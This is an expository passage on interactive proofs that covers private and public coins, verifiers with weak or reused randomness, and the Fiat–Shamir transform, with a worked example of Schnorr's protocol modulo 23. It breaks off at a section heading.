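The verifier can use the decoys to detect the false claim. If the claim were true, about 500 decoys would have positive probability, but about 667 do. The prover would have to say that 167 of these have probability zero, without knowing which numbers are decoys. Even the rarest outcomes on the list are as likely to be samples as decoys, and the verifier catches the prover if it gives a real sample probability zero. The prover's chance of choosing only decoys all 167 times is about 2^−167. A prover that knew the verifier's coins could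 choose 167 decoys and pass.

With s samples, the first check produces about s²/N matches, so the verifier needs at least about √N samples to see any.

No interactive proof can do much better for these quantities, even with private coins and unlimited communication. Consider the claim that D is uniform on all N numbers. If the claim is true, the verifier knows the distribution as well as the prover does, so it can simulate the honest prover. If D is uniform on only half of the numbers, this simulation is a cheating strategy that the protocol must reject. The verifier could therefore test the claim without a prover, which takes on the order of √N samples, because with far fewer it would usually see no repeated numbers in either case.

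*Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties* (Herman, 2024) gives a two-message public-coin protocol that uses about N^(2/3) samples and as many bits. The verifier sends its coins as a list of uniformly random numbers, and the prover states their probabilities. The verifier then draws its samples and, for each group of numbers with about the same stated probability p, checks that the average probability is p and the average squared probability is p². If both are true, the variance is zero and every number in the group has probability p.

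The verifier estimates the squares by counting three-way matches between the list and two fresh sets of samples. When all three have size s, there are about s³/N² such matches, so s has to be at least about N^(2/3). The public-coin verifier avoids the need for secret decoys by taking more samples.

The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Samples | Bits exchanged | Samples for N = 10^12 |
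|---|---|---|---|
| No prover | N | none | 10^12 |
| Private coins (Herman and Rothblum) | √N | √N | 10^6 |
| Public coins (Herman) | N^(2/3) | N^(2/3) | 10^8 |
| Public coins, full description of D (Chiesa and Gur) | √N | N | 10^6 |

The gap between having no prover and having one is proved, as is the need for √N samples. The gap between √N and N^(2/3) is only between known protocols. Chiesa and Gur proved that a public-coin protocol for these quantities needs c·s to be at least about N, a bound that a protocol with √N samples and √N bits would satisfy. Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, list whether such a protocol exists as an open problem. If communication is unlimited, there is no gap, because the prover can send a full description of D and the verifier can check it with about √N samples.

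Reversing the claim gives a much larger gap. Canonne and colleagues let the prover claim that D is far from uniform, and their one-round protocol needs only a constant number of samples. The decoy idea shows why so few are enough. The verifier tosses a coin, sends either a sample or a uniformly random number, and asks the prover which it sent. If D is at distance at least 0.9 from uniform, a prover that knows D can be right at least 95 percent of the time. If the distance is at most 0.1, no prover can be right more than 55 percent of the time. If the verifier asks 20 questions and requires at least 15 correct answers, an honest prover almost always passes and a cheating prover passes less than 6 percent of the time, whatever the size of N.

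Without a prover, this task takes on the order of N/log N samples. Chiesa and Gur's argument also applies here, so c·s must be at least about N/log N in a public-coin protocol.

*Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that can restrict their sampling to a chosen part of the domain. According to Du and colleagues, this access reduces the number of samples to a power of log N.

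### When the prover can work out the message

Private coins help in these protocols because the verifier's message changes with its sample. For protocols with one question and one reply, Du and colleagues proved that the advantage disappears if the message is nearly the same for almost every sample.

Suppose a verifier samples 10,000 people's ages and sends their average, rounded to the nearest ten years. If the true mean is 42 and the standard deviation is 20, the sample average will almost certainly be between 41 and 43, so the verifier will send 40. A prover that knows the distribution can predict this without seeing the sample.

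Du and colleagues reached this result by studying verifiers with sensitive data. Their protocols satisfy differential privacy, which means that adding or removing one sample changes the probability of any set of conversations by a factor of at most e^η, plus a small constant δ. If the verifier has s samples, and if η is at most about 1/√s and δ is at most about 1/s^(5/2), one can use earlier theorems to rewrite the verifier's program so that its messages are replicable. Two runs of the rewritten program with the same internal coins and independent sets of samples almost always produce the same message.

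The prover then knows roughly how likely each message is, whatever sample the verifier has. The verifier may still have ordinary secret coins, but hashing can handle those, as in the Goldwasser–Sipser conversion. In the new protocol, the verifier sends only a random string. The prover replies with a message m that the original verifier could have sent and an answer to it. The verifier then draws its samples and uses them to compute the probability p that the original verifier would have sent m, and the probability that it would then have accepted the answer.

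A cheating prover might choose an unlikely message that it happens to have a good answer to. To prevent this, the random string assigns each message a number u between 0 and 1, and the verifier multiplies its probability of accepting by

400p² / (u² + 400p²).

If one message is practically certain, p is close to 1, and so is the factor for every u. If there are 1,000 equally likely messages, the honest prover looks for one with u of at most 0.006, which makes the factor at least 0.92. A prover with a good answer to only one of the 1,000 messages has to use that message's u, and if u is 1/2, the factor is 0.0016.

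Suppose the original protocol errs at most 0.1 percent of the time and its messages differ between samples at most once in 10,000 runs. Then the public-coin version accepts true claims with probability at least 73.3 percent and false ones with probability at most 9.43 percent. It uses the same number of samples as the original, but the verifier may need far more computing time.

The isolated-numbers protocol is at the other extreme, since a new sample gives a new message. Herman and Rothblum's list of samples and decoys also changes with the sample, and it satisfies only a very weak form of privacy, with η around log s. Du and colleagues point out that private coins reduce the complexity there from about N^(2/3) to √N, but this compares the best known protocols and could change if someone finds a better public-coin one. Their theorem does show that keeping a sample secret is not enough to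 protect a verifier. The verifier's questions must also change with the sample, and the same applies to an auditor of an AI system.

### Verifiers with almost no memory

Private coins are also stronger when the verifier can read the whole input but has a fixed amount of memory, however long the input is. Gezer and Say give palindromes as an example in *Finite State Verifiers with Both Private and Public Coins*. A verifier with fixed memory cannot check that a string of 0s and 1s reads the same in both directions, even with unlimited public coins and time, but it can do so in linear time with a constant number of private coins.

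One way to verify that a string is a palindrome uses two imaginary readers. One reads the string from left to right, the other from right to left. At each step, the prover reports what both readers see. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one reader and checks the prover's reports about that reader against the string. For the string 0100, the readers see 1 and 0 at the second step. To hide the difference, the prover has to lie about one of them, and the verifier catches the lie with probability at least 1/2. If the coin were public, the prover would lie about the reader the verifier wasn't checking.

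With public coins, this verifier cannot keep a secret, because a prover that sees every toss can work out the verifier's entire state. The usual conversion from private to public coins does not help either, because the verifier would have to store a hash function and a sequence of coins, both of which get longer with the input.

Gezer and Say also proved that a few private coins are enough for much harder problems. With a constant number of private coins and as many public coins as it needs, such a verifier can check exactly the problems in P, which are those a computer can solve in polynomial time. Its error can be made arbitrarily small, and it runs in expected polynomial time, apart from a small chance that a cheating prover keeps it running forever.

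### Hiding that depends on one-way functions

In the protocols described so far, the hidden coins are safe even from a prover with unlimited computing power. When the verifier sends a 4 that could equally well have been a 3, such a prover still cannot determine which it was.

A verifier can also hide coins r by sending f(r), where f is a one-way function. If f is injective, the message determines r, and r stays secret only because f is hard to invert. A prover that can invert f learns r, so if soundness depends on keeping r secret, the protocol is at best an argument rather than a proof.

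Zero-knowledge arguments convince the verifier without revealing anything except that the claim is true. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues, 2026) shows that if auxiliary-input one-way functions do not exist, every constant-round private-coin zero-knowledge argument has a constant-round public-coin version. An auxiliary-input one-way function is a weak type of one-way function, defined as a family of functions labelled by public strings in which no efficient algorithm can invert every member. The conversion to public coins can keep the increase in each error below 1/q for any chosen polynomial q.

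Without such functions, an efficient algorithm can take a message the verifier produced with coins r and draw new coins r′ at random from all the coins that would have produced the same message. To anyone who sees only the message, r and r′ look almost alike, so the verifier can publish r and use r′ for the rest of the protocol. It can wait to draw r′ until the prover has replied, so it has nothing to keep secret in the meantime. Chakraborty and colleagues apply this step to each of the verifier's messages in turn. The number of rounds has to be constant because each application makes the programs polynomially slower.

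In the graph protocol, the verifier would tell the prover which graph it had picked and the renumbering that produced H. After the prover replied with 1 or 2, the verifier would pick again, at random, from all the ways of getting H from either graph, and accept if the reply matched the graph in this second pick. If the graphs are isomorphic, the second pick is equally likely to be either graph, so a cheating prover succeeds only half the time even though it has seen the first pick. This is only an illustration, since a verifier that could make the second pick could decide whether the graphs are isomorphic without a prover.

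This conversion does not contradict Chiesa and Gur's separation. To replace its secrets in their protocol, the verifier would need new samples from D that fit the message it had already sent. If it had sent a 4, it would have to choose between 3 and 4 according to their probabilities under D. It does not know those probabilities and could not compute them even with unlimited computing power. The separation for distributions therefore holds whether or not one-way functions exist.

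## Verifiers with no coins, short seeds or reused coins

The theorems so far assume that the verifier tosses fair, independent coins and uses each one once. A real verifier may have no coins, coins that follow a pattern, a short random seed that a program stretches into a longer string, or coins it has used before. Depending on the case, the proof may keep all of its soundness, some of it or none.

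### No coins

If the verifier tosses no coins, a conversation can prove only what a written proof can. A deterministic verifier V computes each question using only the statement x and any earlier answers. A prover that has V's program can therefore compute every question in advance and send all its answers at once. Anyone can then check them in polynomial time by running V on x and those answers.

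If x is true, the honest prover makes V accept with probability at least 2/3. Without coins this probability can only be 0 or 1, so it is 1, and the honest prover's list of answers passes. If x is false, no list passes, because a prover could then send the same answers one at a time and make V accept with certainty, which soundness rules out. The list is therefore a written proof of x, which puts the problem in NP. In *Fiat-Shamir in the Plain Model from Derandomization* (2024), Chen, Rothblum and Tell call a conversation with a coinless verifier "fully predictable". The argument covers any deterministic verifier, including a language model run without sampling.

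A logarithmic number of coins doesn't help either, and Leshkowitz calls that much randomness "clearly useless". With c·log n coins there are only n^c possible conversations, which is a polynomial number, so the prover can write them all out. With 10 coins, for example, there are 1,024. The reader checks that V accepts in at least two thirds of the conversations, and that the prover gives the same answer in any two whose questions have been the same up to that point. Without the second check, the prover could fit its answers to coins it is not supposed to see.

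This does not mean that a verifier can simply drop the coins from a working protocol. Freivalds' check with the vector fixed at (1, 1) accepts false products. But if the soundness error is small enough, and the coins come before the prover's only message, then most fixed strings are safe even when the prover knows them. Suppose that statements are n bits long and that repetition has brought the error down to 2^(−2n). For each false statement, at most a fraction 2^(−2n) of the coin strings allow a reply that the verifier would accept. There are at most 2^n false statements, so the fraction of strings that are bad for any of them is at most

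2^n × 2^(−2n) = 2^(−n).

A pair of 20-vertex graphs takes 380 bits to describe, 190 for each graph. All but a fraction 2^(−380) of the strings are therefore safe for every pair, so even a prover who knows such a string in advance cannot find a false claim to use it on. *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) relies on this fact. *Multiplicative and Additive Extractors for Low Entropy Samplable Sources Under Reduced Assumptions* (2026) has a related lemma that turns private-coin proofs with a constant number of rounds into nondeterministic circuits if the verifier is sufficiently more likely to accept true claims than false ones.

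The verifier needs a new string for each input length. A random string will almost certainly work, but no one knows how to compute a safe one without coins or unproved assumptions. The argument therefore shows only that two-message public-coin proofs are in NP/poly, which is NP with a short fixed hint for each input length, not that they are in NP.

If the prover originally spoke before the coins, the count must also cover every message it could have sent. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of 32-bit numbers is 32 million bits long, so by this method Freivalds' check would need more than 32 million rounds to be safe with vectors published in advance, but even 334 rounds take more work than multiplying the matrices. *How Much Randomness is Needed to Convert MA Protocols to AM Protocols?* (2026) proves that if the protocols are allowed to fail on a small fraction of inputs, the number of coins needed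 after moving them to the front is at most a fixed polynomial in the original number.

### Partly predictable coins

Min-entropy measures how unpredictable the verifier's coins are in the cases between no coins and perfect coins. A string of coins has min-entropy k if its most likely outcome has probability 2^(−k), so m fair and independent coins have min-entropy m.

Take a protocol that uses m coins and has soundness error e when they are uniform. Fix a false claim and any strategy for the prover. Each of the 2^m coin strings now leads either to acceptance or to rejection. Let B be the set of strings that lead to acceptance, which Goldreich and Leshkowitz call accepting coins. Under uniform coins the verifier accepts with probability |B|/2^m, which is at most e, so B has at most e·2^m members. If the coins have only k bits of min-entropy, each member of B comes up with probability at most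 2^(−k), and therefore

Pr[accept] ≤ |B| × 2^(−k) ≤ e × 2^(m−k).

Each missing bit of randomness at most doubles the soundness error. This bound holds for any number of rounds and for both private and public coins. It also holds against a prover that knows exactly how the coins deviate from uniform, because the bound covers every prover strategy.

Twenty rounds of Freivalds' check on 1,000-by-1,000 matrices use 20,000 coins and have a soundness error of 2^(−20). If a fault makes the first coin of ten of the vectors always come up 0, the min-entropy falls to 19,990 bits and the bound on the soundness error rises to 2^(−20) × 2^10, or 1 in 1,024. A prover can reach this bound exactly by putting one wrong entry in the first column of C. The ten faulty vectors multiply that column by zero, so they never detect the wrong entry, and each of the other ten misses it half the time.

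If the same fault affects all twenty vectors, the bound rises to 1. The prover's error in the first column passes every time, even though 19,980 of the 20,000 coins are perfectly random. Adding rounds with the same fault would not lower the bound.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose the coins are independent but each comes up heads 51 percent of the time. Each coin then has about 0.971 bits of min-entropy, so 20,000 of them are about 571 bits short, and the bound is 2^551, which is useless. But Freivalds' argument needs only one uncertain coin in each vector, and a wrong product passes each round with probability at most 0.51. The error after 20 rounds is therefore at most about 1 in 700,000, compared with 1 in 1,048,576 for fair coins.

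The shortfall is much larger when a program expands a short seed into a long challenge. A 40-bit seed can produce at most 2^40 different challenges, so a 128-bit challenge made from it has at most 40 bits of min-entropy. The bound then multiplies the original error by at least 2^88, so it guarantees protection only if that error was below 2^-88.

For example, suppose a prover commits to a polynomial and claims that it equals a known one, and the verifier compares their values at one random point of a field with 2^128 elements. Two different polynomials of degree at most 1,000 agree on at most 1,000 points, so the error is at most 1,000/2^128. If the point instead comes from a generator with 2^40 distinct, equally likely outputs, the error is at most 1,000/2^40, or about one in a billion. This bound is far weaker, but the check still works.

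If the original error is instead 2^(−80), the bound is 2^(−80) × 2^88 = 256, which guarantees nothing because a probability is never more than 1. An error of 2^(−80) allows a cheating strategy to succeed on up to 2^48 of the 2^128 possible challenges, and the generator produces only 2^40. In the polynomial check, the error is this large when the degree is 2^48, and the prover could then make its polynomial agree with the known one at every point the generator can produce.

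The value of k also depends on what the prover knows when it commits itself. If the seed is the time in microseconds and the prover knows the second, at most about 20 bits remain unknown, however long the seed is.

Formal soundness proofs usually assume that the verifier's coins are sufficiently random. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof about a protocol for verifying changes to a hash-based data structure. The proof assumes that the challenges are uniform and independent. The running program computes its challenges from the transcript, and the paper lists as unproved whether they have those properties.

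### Pseudorandom coins

Verifiers still routinely use short seeds, because a good pseudorandom generator protects them against provers with limited computing power. The generator's output has no more min-entropy than its seed, but these provers cannot exploit the difference between that output and a truly random string. A generator is safe against tests of size t, up to an advantage δ, if every test of that size accepts its output and a truly random string with probabilities that differ by at most δ.

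This protects the verifier because, for any fixed false claim, a cheating prover and the verifier can be combined into one program that tests the generator. The program takes a string, uses it as the verifier's coins, runs the whole conversation and outputs the verdict. It outputs "accept" with probability at most e on truly random strings. If it did so with probability above e + δ on the generator's output, the generator would fail the test. So if the prover and verifier together are smaller than t, the soundness error is at most e + δ.

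No such t covers a prover with unlimited power. It can list all the seeds, discard those that do not fit the challenges it has seen, and compute the remaining challenges. With a 40-bit seed, even an ordinary computer that tests a billion seeds per second finishes the list in about 18 minutes. With a 256-bit seed, no physical computer could finish, but the theorem still holds only for provers with limited computing power. Replacing true coins with pseudorandom ones therefore turns a proof into an argument, which a prover can defeat by breaking the generator.

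Barak and colleagues point out a gap in this reasoning when the prover chooses the claim during the conversation. The test would then have to check whether the verifier had accepted a false claim, which may be impossible. They close the gap by starting from an argument of knowledge, a protocol in which one can extract a written proof of the claim from any prover that succeeds. With truly random coins, the extraction works for practically every claim the verifier accepts. If it failed noticeably more often with pseudorandom coins, the test could detect those failures instead of false claims.

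### Trying every seed

A verifier can also avoid picking a random seed by trying every seed. Consider a two-message public-coin proof in which every true claim has an acceptable reply to every coin string, while a false claim has an acceptable reply to at most a third of the strings. Suppose a generator turns each 20-bit seed into a coin string, and for every false claim at least one of the 1,048,576 resulting strings has no acceptable reply. The prover replies to every resulting string, and the verifier checks all the replies. A true claim passes every check, and a false claim fails at least one.

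This verifier tosses no coins and keeps no secrets, so the prover has nothing to predict. The result is still a proof rather than an argument, even if the prover knows the entire list in advance. The seed can have only about log n bits, because the list must have polynomial length.

The generator must meet a harder requirement than before, because the relevant test is whether any acceptable reply to a string exists, including any that an unlimited prover could find. The tests are nondeterministic circuits. *One-Sided-Error Parameterized Reductions for the Minimum Distance and Shortest Vector Problems* (2026) defines these as circuits that have extra input wires and accept if some setting of those wires makes the output 1.

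No one has built such a generator without assuming that some function is hard to compute. The generator derives its output from a table of that function's values, and any test that distinguished the output from random strings would yield a small circuit for the function. If the function is hard, it has no small circuit, so no such test exists.

Klivans and van Melkebeek used this method in *Graph Nonisomorphism has Subexponential Size Proofs Unless the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy Collapses* (1998). Their strongest assumption was that, for some ε > 0, some problem in NE ∩ coNE needs circuits of size 2^(εn), even if the circuits contain gates that solve satisfiability in one step. NE ∩ coNE is the class of problems whose "yes" and "no" answers both have written proofs checkable in time 2^O(n). The assumption implies that AM = NP, where AM is the class of problems with two-message public-coin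 proofs, so graph non-isomorphism would have short written proofs. Miltersen and Variyam reached the same conclusion in *Derandomizing Arthur-Merlin Games using Hitting Sets* (1999) from the weaker assumption that the problem is hard for nondeterministic circuits of that size.

In the journal version of their paper, Klivans and van Melkebeek also prove a result under the much milder assumption that exponential time and the third level of the polynomial hierarchy are different classes, which few theorists doubt. Under this assumption, every problem in AM has written proofs of subexponential size, at least for infinitely many input lengths.

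Checking every seed makes the verifier slower. Chen and Tell (2022), in *When Arthur has Neither Random Coins nor Time to Spare*, start with a public-coin proof with a fixed number c of messages and a verifier that runs in time T. Under their hardness assumptions, a verifier without coins can check the same claims in time close to n × T^⌈c/2⌉. If T is n², that is about n³ for two messages and n⁷ for six. They also show that this is close to the best possible, under a strong assumption about how hard it is to count a formula's solutions.

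Chen and Tell avoid nearly all of this overhead by settling for an argument. False claims with convincing proofs may exist, but no efficient program can find one, except with negligible probability. In each round, their verifier computes a list of candidate coins from the conversation so far and tries them all. For example, it can check the number of solutions of a formula with n variables and size 2^o(n) in time 2^(εn), for any ε > 0. Soundness holds against provers that run in time 2^O(n). It is widely thought that no verifier this fast can avoid accepting any false proof.

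Chen and colleagues extended the approach to proofs with many rounds, and so to every problem in PSPACE. They assume that some function can be computed in polynomial time, but that no efficient algorithm can find inputs on which a program with little memory computes it correctly. Under an assumption of this type, every PSPACE problem has a deterministic polynomial-time verifier that no prover can fool in time polynomial in the honest prover's running time, which is exponential.

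That guarantee depends on limiting the prover. If NP and PSPACE differ, as most theorists believe, then some false claims have proofs that this verifier accepts, and a prover with enough time to search all possible proofs will find them. The guarantee also covers only uniform provers, meaning a single program for all input lengths. A separate program for each length could have a false proof written into it, and that proof would work every time because the verifier has no coins.

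*Instance-Wise Hardness and Refutation versus Derandomization for Arthur-Merlin Protocols* (van Melkebeek and Mocelin Sdroievski, 2025) weakened the assumption needed for a true proof from hardness for circuits to hardness for ordinary protocols. Suppose a nondeterministic algorithm computes a function in time n^a, with outputs as long as the inputs. If every AM protocol that runs in time n^c, with c of order (log a)², computes the function correctly on only finitely many inputs, then AM = NP.

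They also proved an equivalence with a compression problem. The problem involves a program that compresses n-bit strings to n^ε bits and an AM protocol for restoring them that almost never outputs a wrong string without reporting failure. There are too few short strings to encode all the long ones, so the protocol must fail on nearly all n-bit strings. With coins, one can find a string on which it fails by picking one at random. Without coins, a nondeterministic polynomial-time algorithm can find a short list containing such a string exactly when there is a generator of the kind needed to put AM in NP. The strings this generator produces may depend on the claim.

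Proving even a subexponential version of AM = NP without assumptions was an open problem when that paper appeared in September 2025, and work from 2026 still assumes lower bounds for nondeterministic circuits. One obstacle is that the verifier needs coins relative to some oracles, which are black boxes that both parties can query. *How Much Randomness is Needed to Convert MA Protocols to AM Protocols?* gives such an oracle for proofs in which the prover speaks first, so no argument that works with every oracle can remove the coins from those proofs.

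### Reused coins

Even perfectly random coins can fail to ensure soundness if the verifier uses them more than once. Barak and colleagues study a prover that can restart the verifier on the same coins any number of times. A smart card acting as the verifier might be open to this if it cannot reliably store its state. After each restart, the verifier has no record of the earlier conversations, but the prover has a record of them all and may choose a different claim each time.

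The graph protocol fails if the verifier reuses its coins. The prover first makes the true claim that G1 and G3 are not isomorphic. The verifier tosses its hidden coin and sends a renumbered graph, and the prover can tell which of the two it came from. The prover then restarts the verifier and makes the false claim that G1 and G2 are not isomorphic. The coin comes up the same way as before, so the prover already knows the answer. After one honest run of 20 rounds, the prover can cheat in all 20 rounds of the next run.

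How much the verdicts reveal depends on how detailed they are. Suppose a verifier uses the same 20 secret vectors for Freivalds' check on every 1,000-by-1,000 product and announces only "accept" or "reject". Until the first false product passes, the prover receives "reject" each time, so it could have written down all its attempts in advance. The chance that one of q attempts passes is therefore at most q × 2^(−20). For 22 attempts this is about 1 in 48,000.

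If the verifier also reports which vectors detected an error, 22 attempts are enough. The prover submits 21 products, each with a single entry that is too large by 1, in a different column each time. A vector misses the error in column j exactly when its j-th entry is 0, so the prover learns 21 entries of every vector from the reports. It then solves 20 equations in 21 unknowns to find a row of errors that all the vectors miss, and its next product, which contains those errors, is certain to pass. If the verifier announced the vectors themselves, the prover could compute such a row after one attempt.

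If a verifier reuses its coins, a prover that sees only whether each proof is accepted can still find an error that passes by trying many. An error of +1 in one column and −1 in another, in the same row, passes if the two columns have the same coin in each of the 20 vectors. There are 499,500 pairs of columns, and the chance that at least one pair lets such an error pass is about 38 percent.

Barak and colleagues proved that proofs that stay sound when the prover can restart the verifier with the same coins exist only for problems in NP/poly. The verifier has a fixed number m of coins, while the prover can run as many sessions as it needs. After each session, the prover can rule out the coin strings that do not fit the verifier's behaviour. If every new session could cut the remaining set by at least 1 percent, about 69m sessions would leave a single string. So the prover must eventually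 reach a point where no further session is certain to rule out that many. From then on, it can predict most of what the verifier will do, and almost the same argument applies as the one that places proofs with coinless verifiers in NP. The record of the sessions up to that point serves as the fixed hint that NP/poly allows.

A two-message public-coin proof can remain sound when the verifier is restarted because the prover already sees all the coins before it replies. The soundness error only has to be small enough that the same coins are safe for every claim.

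Arguments can do better than proofs when the verifier reuses its coins. Barak and colleagues take a public-coin argument of knowledge with a fixed number of rounds and replace the verifier's coins with a secret key for a pseudorandom function. The verifier computes each challenge by applying the function to the conversation so far. A prover that restarts the verifier and sends the same messages gets the same challenges. If it changes a message, the next challenge looks freshly random, so what it learned earlier no longer helps.

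The prover can still send different messages until it gets a favorable challenge. Barak and colleagues limit this advantage by turning a restarting prover into an ordinary one. The ordinary prover runs the restarting one internally, answers most of its messages with random challenges of its own, and forwards only c messages to the real verifier, where c is the number of rounds. It succeeds if those c messages are the ones from the winning session. If the restarting prover sends M messages in total, the ordinary prover guesses them correctly with probability at least 1/M^c, so restarts raise the error by a factor of at most M^c, apart from the small chance of telling the function from a random one.

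With 3 rounds and 1,000 messages, the factor is a billion, which raises an error of 2^(−128) to about 2^(−98). With 20 rounds, the factor is 10^60 and the bound gives no protection. A prover with unlimited computing power could also work out the key from the challenges it has seen. The Fiat–Shamir transform likewise computes each challenge from the conversation so far, but it uses a public hash function instead of a secret key.

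## The Fiat–Shamir transform and what is proved about it

A verifier that computes its challenges with a secret key still has to take part in every conversation, and nobody without the key can check the challenges. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed computing them with a public hash function, a fixed program that turns an input of any length into a short string that looks random. The prover computes the challenges itself and publishes the whole conversation as one message. Unlike an ordinary transcript, this message can convince people who were absent, because they can recompute the challenges. This is useful when many readers need to check the same proof, as when thousands of computers check a transaction on a blockchain.

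### Computing the challenges

In a three-move protocol, the prover sends a first message a, the verifier replies with a random challenge c, and the prover sends an answer s. To prove a statement x without interaction, the prover computes

c = H(x, a)

and publishes a and s. The reader computes c in the same way and applies the original verifier's test. In a protocol with more rounds, the i-th challenge is H(x, a₁, …, a_i), the hash of the statement and all the prover's messages so far. If the prover changes a message, the challenge that follows it and all later challenges change too. Hashing only the latest message is not enough when there are several rounds.

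The hash must include the statement whenever the prover can choose what to claim. Otherwise the prover could fix a, compute c, and only then look for a false statement that the verifier would accept with that c. Mittelbach and Venturi, in *Fiat–Shamir for Highly Sound Protocols is Instantiable*, mention the Helios voting protocol as a case where leaving out the statement can cause problems.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, use the transform in a protocol for checking the output of a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Each challenge is a hash of the statement, the commitments to the model's weights, and every earlier message and challenge. They note that one can add the output of a randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers, but that it cannot replace the hash of the transcript. If it did, a prover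 could read the beacon's number before writing the message that the number was supposed to test.

The transform works only for public-coin protocols, because the prover computes the hash and so knows every random bit the verifier would have used. In the private-coin protocol for graph non-isomorphism, the prover could then answer correctly just by repeating the result of the verifier's hidden coin toss.

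### Schnorr's protocol modulo 23

Claus Schnorr's identification protocol of 1989 lets a prover show that it knows a secret number without revealing it. A small version uses powers of 2 modulo 23, meaning the remainder after division by 23:

| k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^k mod 23 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

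Since 2^11 = 2,048 leaves remainder 1, the powers repeat every 11 steps, so arithmetic on the exponents can be done modulo 11. The prover's secret is w = 7, and its public key is y = 2^7 = 13. Anyone can find w from y with this table, but no known method for ordinary computers is fast enough in a well-chosen group with about 2^256 elements.

1. The prover picks a random k from 0 to 10 and sends a = 2^k.
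2. The verifier sends a random challenge c from 0 to 10.
3. The prover sends s = k + cw mod 11.

The verifier accepts if 2^s = a·y^c modulo 23.

Suppose the prover picks k = 3 and sends a = 8. The verifier sends c = 5, and the prover answers s = 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11. The left side of the test is 2^5 = 32, which is 9 modulo 23. Since 13^5 is 4 modulo 23, the right side is 8 × 4 = 32, which is also 9. The answer doesn't reveal w, because k is random and makes every value of s equally likely.

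Every number in the bottom row of the table is a power of 2, so the claim that some w exists is trivially true. The protocol instead supports the claim that the prover knows w. If the challenge had been 6, the answer to the same first message would have been 3 + 6 × 7 = 45, or 1 modulo 11. From the two answers, anyone can compute

w = (5 − 1)/(5 − 6) = −4 = 7 mod 11.

A prover that can answer two different challenges after the same first message can work out w, so a prover that cannot work out w can answer at most one of the 11 possible challenges.

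If the prover learns in advance that the challenge will be 5, it can pass without w by working backwards. It first picks an answer, say s = 8, and then computes the first message that fits it:

a = 2^8 / 13^5 = 3/4 = 3 × 6 = 18 mod 23.

Dividing by 4 is the same as multiplying by 6 modulo 23, because 4 × 6 = 24 leaves remainder 1. The prover sends 18, receives 5 as expected, and answers 8. The test passes because the left side, 2^8, and the right side, 18 × 4 = 72, both equal 3 modulo 23.

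With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the challenge c is H(13, a), so the forger can't compute c until it has chosen a, which it needs c to compute. Suppose it has prepared a = 18 for the challenge 5, but H(13, 18) is 2. The reader then compares 2^8 = 3 with 18 × 13^2, which is 6, and rejects. If the forger changes a, the hash value also changes. The honest prover doesn't need c to compute a. If H(13, 8) is 10, it computes s = 3 + 10 × 7 = 73, or 7 modulo 11, and publishes (8, 7). The reader finds 13 on both sides.

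Adding a document m to the hash, so that c = H(y, a, m), turns the proof into a digital signature. The pair (a, s) shows that someone who knew w signed m, and if the group is large, the pair almost certainly fails verification for any other document.

In the small group, the forger can still succeed by trying repeatedly. Each time it picks c and s and computes a, H(13, a) has about a 1-in-11 chance of equaling c. In a group of 2^256 elements, the chance is 2^(−256), and computing w from y would be easier.

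### Every hash is a new attempt

The standard soundness proof treats H as a random oracle. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) defines this as a public, uniformly random function that every party can evaluate in one computational step. The first query on an input draws a fresh random value, and later queries on that input return the same value.

Take a three-move public-coin proof with soundness error e, and a false statement x. For a given first message a, call a challenge favourable if some answer to it would make the verifier accept. At most a fraction e of the challenges are favourable for any a, since otherwise a prover could send that a to the interactive verifier and succeed more often than e allows. When the prover queries (x, a), the oracle draws the challenge after the prover has chosen a. Each new query is therefore favourable with probability at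 most e, whatever the prover has learned from earlier ones. The prover may also publish a first message that it never queried, and then the reader's query is one more draw. For a prover that makes Q queries,

Pr[accept] ≤ (Q + 1) × e.

The bound also holds if the prover chooses the false statement during the attack, because each query fixes both a statement and a first message. It covers provers with unlimited computing power, as long as they make a limited number of queries. A random oracle has no structure to exploit, so extra computing power helps a prover only by letting it make more queries. With enough queries, a prover will usually find a convincing proof of a false statement. The transformed protocol is therefore an argument in practice, even if the original was a proof.

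Searching in this way is called grinding. In Freivalds' check, the transform would compute the vectors as a hash of A, B and C. With 20 vectors, a prover could expect to find a false product that passes after about a million tries. An interactive verifier would have seen the first false product fail, but the hash lets the prover test products privately and publish only one that passes.

An interactive error of 2^(−40) gives a cheating prover about one chance in a trillion, which is low enough for many purposes. After the transform, a prover that computes 2^50 hashes can expect about 2^50 × 2^(−40) = 1,024 favourable challenges if the protocol allows a cheating strategy that reaches the error bound. At a billion hashes per second, computing all 2^50 hashes takes about 13 days, and the first success comes after about 18 minutes on average. Keeping this prover's chance of success to 2^(−40)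 would require an interactive error of about 2^(−90).

Even that is not enough against a quantum computer that can make 2^50 queries, because the bound for three-move protocols then grows with Q² instead of Q, and 2^100 × 2^(−90) is far above 1. In *The Measure-and-Reprogram Technique 2.0*, Don, Fehr and Majenz (2020) used an attack based on Grover's quantum search algorithm to show that this loss cannot be reduced by more than a small constant factor.

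Schnorr's protocol needs a different proof, because every challenge has a valid answer and the difficulty is in computing it. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern's method runs the forger until it produces a proof (a, s), then rewinds it to the moment it queried a and continues with a new random value for the hash. If the forger produces another proof with the same a and a different challenge, the two answers reveal w, as in the small example. So a successful forger could be used to compute w from y, which is supposed to be infeasible. The forger may have queried Q first messages and may choose among them according to the hash values, so its second proof uses the same first message only about once in Q attempts, and the factor Q appears here as well.

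### The loss over many rounds

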